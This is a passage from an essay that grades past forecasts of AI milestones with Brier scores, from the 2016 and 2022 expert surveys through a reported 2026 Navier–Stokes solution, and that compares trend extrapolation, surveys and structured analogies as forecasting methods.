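A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a milestone an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

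Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the survey in early 2023, six and a half years after it took place. He allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. He took only the answers from people who had been asked for dates, and rounded each forecast down to 90%, 50% or 10%, with 10% as the minimum. By his count, the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. The score can be reconstructed from his table:

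| Forecast | Reached | Not reached | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |

The total of 6.80, divided by 32, gives a score of 0.21, which Levermore considered fairly good. The researchers would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

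However, someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that Levermore counted as reached, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known the 31% figure in advance, but the comparison suggests that the researchers were much better at predicting how many milestones would be reached than which ones. To test this, Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31, but by his method the average over all shuffles is about 0.27.

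The researchers gave even odds to four milestones that did not happen: StarCraft, Angry Birds, quick learning of Atari games, and laundry. They gave a 10% chance to six that did happen, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, and answering open-ended questions. They therefore overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language. AlphaGo may have influenced them, but there is no way to tell without the same survey from before the match.

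The score also depends on some debatable verdicts. Levermore counted the Atari milestone as unmet despite Agent57, perhaps because hundreds of other Atari games exist. He also counted a good high-school history essay as unmet, although ChatGPT had come out three months earlier. Reversing those two verdicts would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. He acknowledged that his judgements were subjective and estimated that between 7 and 15 milestones had been reached.

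### Milestones already met in the 2022 survey

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander was at first amazed by the 2016 forecasts. By his grading, six were too early and six too late, and the essay-writing milestone was reached in 2023, exactly as predicted. But that date comes from the respondents who were asked to give a number of years. The survey paper's combined median was 9.6 years, or early 2026, so the essay forecast was either exactly right or three years too late, depending on which figure is used.

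Alexander lost his admiration when he looked at the summer 2022 repeat of the survey, which had the same wording and mostly new respondents. They expected AI to become able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They expected it to become able to write simple Python programs in 2025, although it had already done so in 2021. The organisers had kept milestones that AI had already reached so that the two surveys would be comparable, and respondents may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something already done.

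ChatGPT was a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey. According to Alexander's judges, it met five more milestones, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be met and the actual order.

He reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. This sounds worse than it is, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. His stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of coming that soon, we would expect only about three to do so.

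Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, and would have chosen much the same number in any year. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date moved three years later, half the shift expected if respondents had given the same number of years both times. If he is right, "about six years" was a good answer in 2016 partly by luck.

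The success of language models changed researchers' expectations about a distant, vague goal far more than about concrete steps towards it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. That date had moved by only one year in the previous six. Forecasts for the 32 specific tasks came forward by an average of one year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

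Question wording had a larger effect than even the 13-year shift. In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave dates put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116.

### Mistaking a quiet spell for slow progress

A forecaster can also read too much into the absence of milestones. In late 2018, Tobias Baumann, a researcher on long-term risks, argued in *Thoughts on short timelines* that AGI had at most a 1–2% chance of arriving within ten years. If it were that close, he expected to see "ground-breaking progress all the time", but he said nothing comparable to AlphaGo had happened since March 2016. He added that heavily funded technologies usually improve smoothly, and that AI already attracted so much excitement that more was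 unlikely to speed it up greatly.

The more often we would expect breakthroughs if AGI were near, the more a period without them counts against AGI being near. Suppose breakthroughs come at random, once every five years on average if AGI is far off and once every two years if it is near. The chance of none in two and a half years is then e^(−2.5/5) = 61% if AGI is far off and e^(−2.5/2) = 29% if it is near. The likelihood ratio is 0.29/0.61, or about 0.47, which would lower a 10% probability of AGI within ten years to 5%. Lowering it to 1.5% would require an average of one breakthrough a year if AGI is near. Baumann's "all the time" implies something like this rate, but he gave no reason for expecting it to be so high.

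The spell was also less quiet than it seemed. The transformer design behind later language models dated from 2017, but it had no televised victory to draw public attention to it. People often recognise a breakthrough only when its consequences appear. One of Baumann's readers replied that computation mattered more than special insights, and predicted that within a decade AI would do high-school mathematics and write text that people couldn't distinguish from a journalist's. Both predictions came true well within that time. Baumann had named transfer between different domains as an example of real progress, and general models have since shown a great deal of it. Spending on AI also grew much more than he expected.

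His forecast is still open, because its ten years end in late 2028. AI can't yet do every intellectual task that a person can, and it is much further from meeting his preferred definition of AGI, under which autonomous machines contribute at least half of the world economy. If AGI has not arrived by the deadline, his 1–2% will earn an almost perfect Brier score of about 0.0002. A forecast of 10% would score 0.01, which is also excellent, so the outcome would hardly show which forecaster had reasoned better.

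A list of present abilities can mislead in a similar way. In November 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what machine learning could do. Each row listed an input and an output, such as a photograph and whether it shows a face, a loan application and whether the applicant will repay, or an English sentence and its French translation. Ng's rule of thumb was that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon.

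Many of the AI abilities that mattered most by 2025 were missing from Ng's table, including conversation, programming, making pictures and solving long mathematical problems. Ng was mainly describing what AI could do when he wrote, and he did so accurately. A reader who used the table as a forecast would have wrongly expected only more rows of the same kind. Language models even fit his format, since they take a piece of text and produce the next word. But repeating that step thousands of times can produce an essay or a program, which takes a person far longer than a second.

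### The forecasts that met 2026

In late summer 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions of which people had solved one in 25 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. A summary by Victoria Bazir gives 20% for the same event by 2030.

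OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. The 60% forecast therefore scores 0.16, and forecasts below 30% score more than 0.49. The 20% forecast for 2030 scores 0.64. If the experts spread that 20% evenly over the period, they gave a solution in the first year about a 4% chance.

The developers were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set its model on all six open Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, who co-created the poker program Libratus and now works at OpenAI.

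Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He had taken part in the panel himself, and had given a Millennium-type result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for such a result was about 2054. His verdicts by group were:

| Forecasters | Todd's verdict |
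|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with excellent records on world events) and the public | Too slow, by the most |
| AI experts | Too slow, by less |
| Todd himself | Faster than most, but still too slow |
| *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress | Events moved at 70–90% of its pace |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast: what they expected in six months took six to 18 |

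Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year before then. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, as most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

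Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also misjudged what percentage scores implied. When ability grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be a sign of rapid progress to come.

His ranking calls for caution because fast progress favors whoever expects the most, and a slowdown would have reversed the order. Company leaders seldom attach probabilities to their statements, and the executives on Brooks's list of self-driving forecasts missed every deadline that had passed by the end of 2025. *AI 2027* also looks a little less accurate in its creators' own review. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on the forecast's numerical measures at about 65%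 of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

The underestimates began before Todd's 18 months. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament and finds that respondents, especially superforecasters, underestimated language models on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. Some forecasts have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median for a computer security test was 20 percentage points too low. Those forecasters were looking only a year ahead and knew the current scores. Murphy and colleagues' experts forecast further ahead, and their median of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 was exceeded within a year.

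### Trends, surveys and structured analogies

Nobody seems to have tested analogy, trend extrapolation and expert surveys on the same set of AI milestones, so the existing record allows only a rough comparison of the three. In a review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its methods are.

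Extrapolating a measured trend has done best over a year or two. It gave a date for superhuman Go that was one year off, while Coulom's guess was much too late. Todd would also have done better to follow the recent trend than to hedge against it. But a trend can mislead, as OpenAI's 2018 estimate of the growth in training computation did, and many milestones have no trend to extend. For example, mathematicians had no scores to plot for the Navier–Stokes problem before it was solved.

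Surveys can cover such questions, and averaging many answers removes some individual errors, but not errors that most experts share, such as the belief that mathematics would take decades. Respondents also rely on trends and analogies, so a survey is not an independent check on those two methods.

Analogies with a single milestone have hardly any record to examine, because the people who draw them seldom give a date and a probability. There is, however, experimental evidence that analogies work better when forecasters use them systematically. In 2007 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two researchers on forecasting methods, published a test of what they called structured analogies. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and asked which of several listed decisions the parties had made. Some experts simply gave their judgement.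 Others followed a procedure:

1. List past conflicts that resemble this one.
2. Rate how similar each of them is.
3. Match the outcome of each past conflict to one of the listed decisions.
4. Leave it to an administrator to derive the forecast from these answers by a fixed rule.

The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while the structured forecasts were right 46% of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. The procedure may only partly explain their higher accuracy, since people who can name two similar cases probably know more about the subject. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

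The results may not apply to AI. Choosing between a few possible decisions is easier than estimating a date. Past disputes are plentiful and mostly unrelated, whereas AI milestones are few and often come from the same laboratories and methods. Five AI analogies may therefore contain little more information than one. Hardly anyone has direct experience of both Go programs and household robots. The similarity ratings also depend on how well the forecaster understands which features matter.

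The procedure could still correct for AlphaGo's fame. Someone forecasting household robots might rate AlphaGo 1 out of 10 for similarity, Watson's move into medicine 3, and self-driving cars 7. They would then record the time from a convincing demonstration to a public service, which was about 13 years for self-driving cars. Having to list several cases would make them less likely to leave out Watson's cancer adviser, which never became a dependable service.
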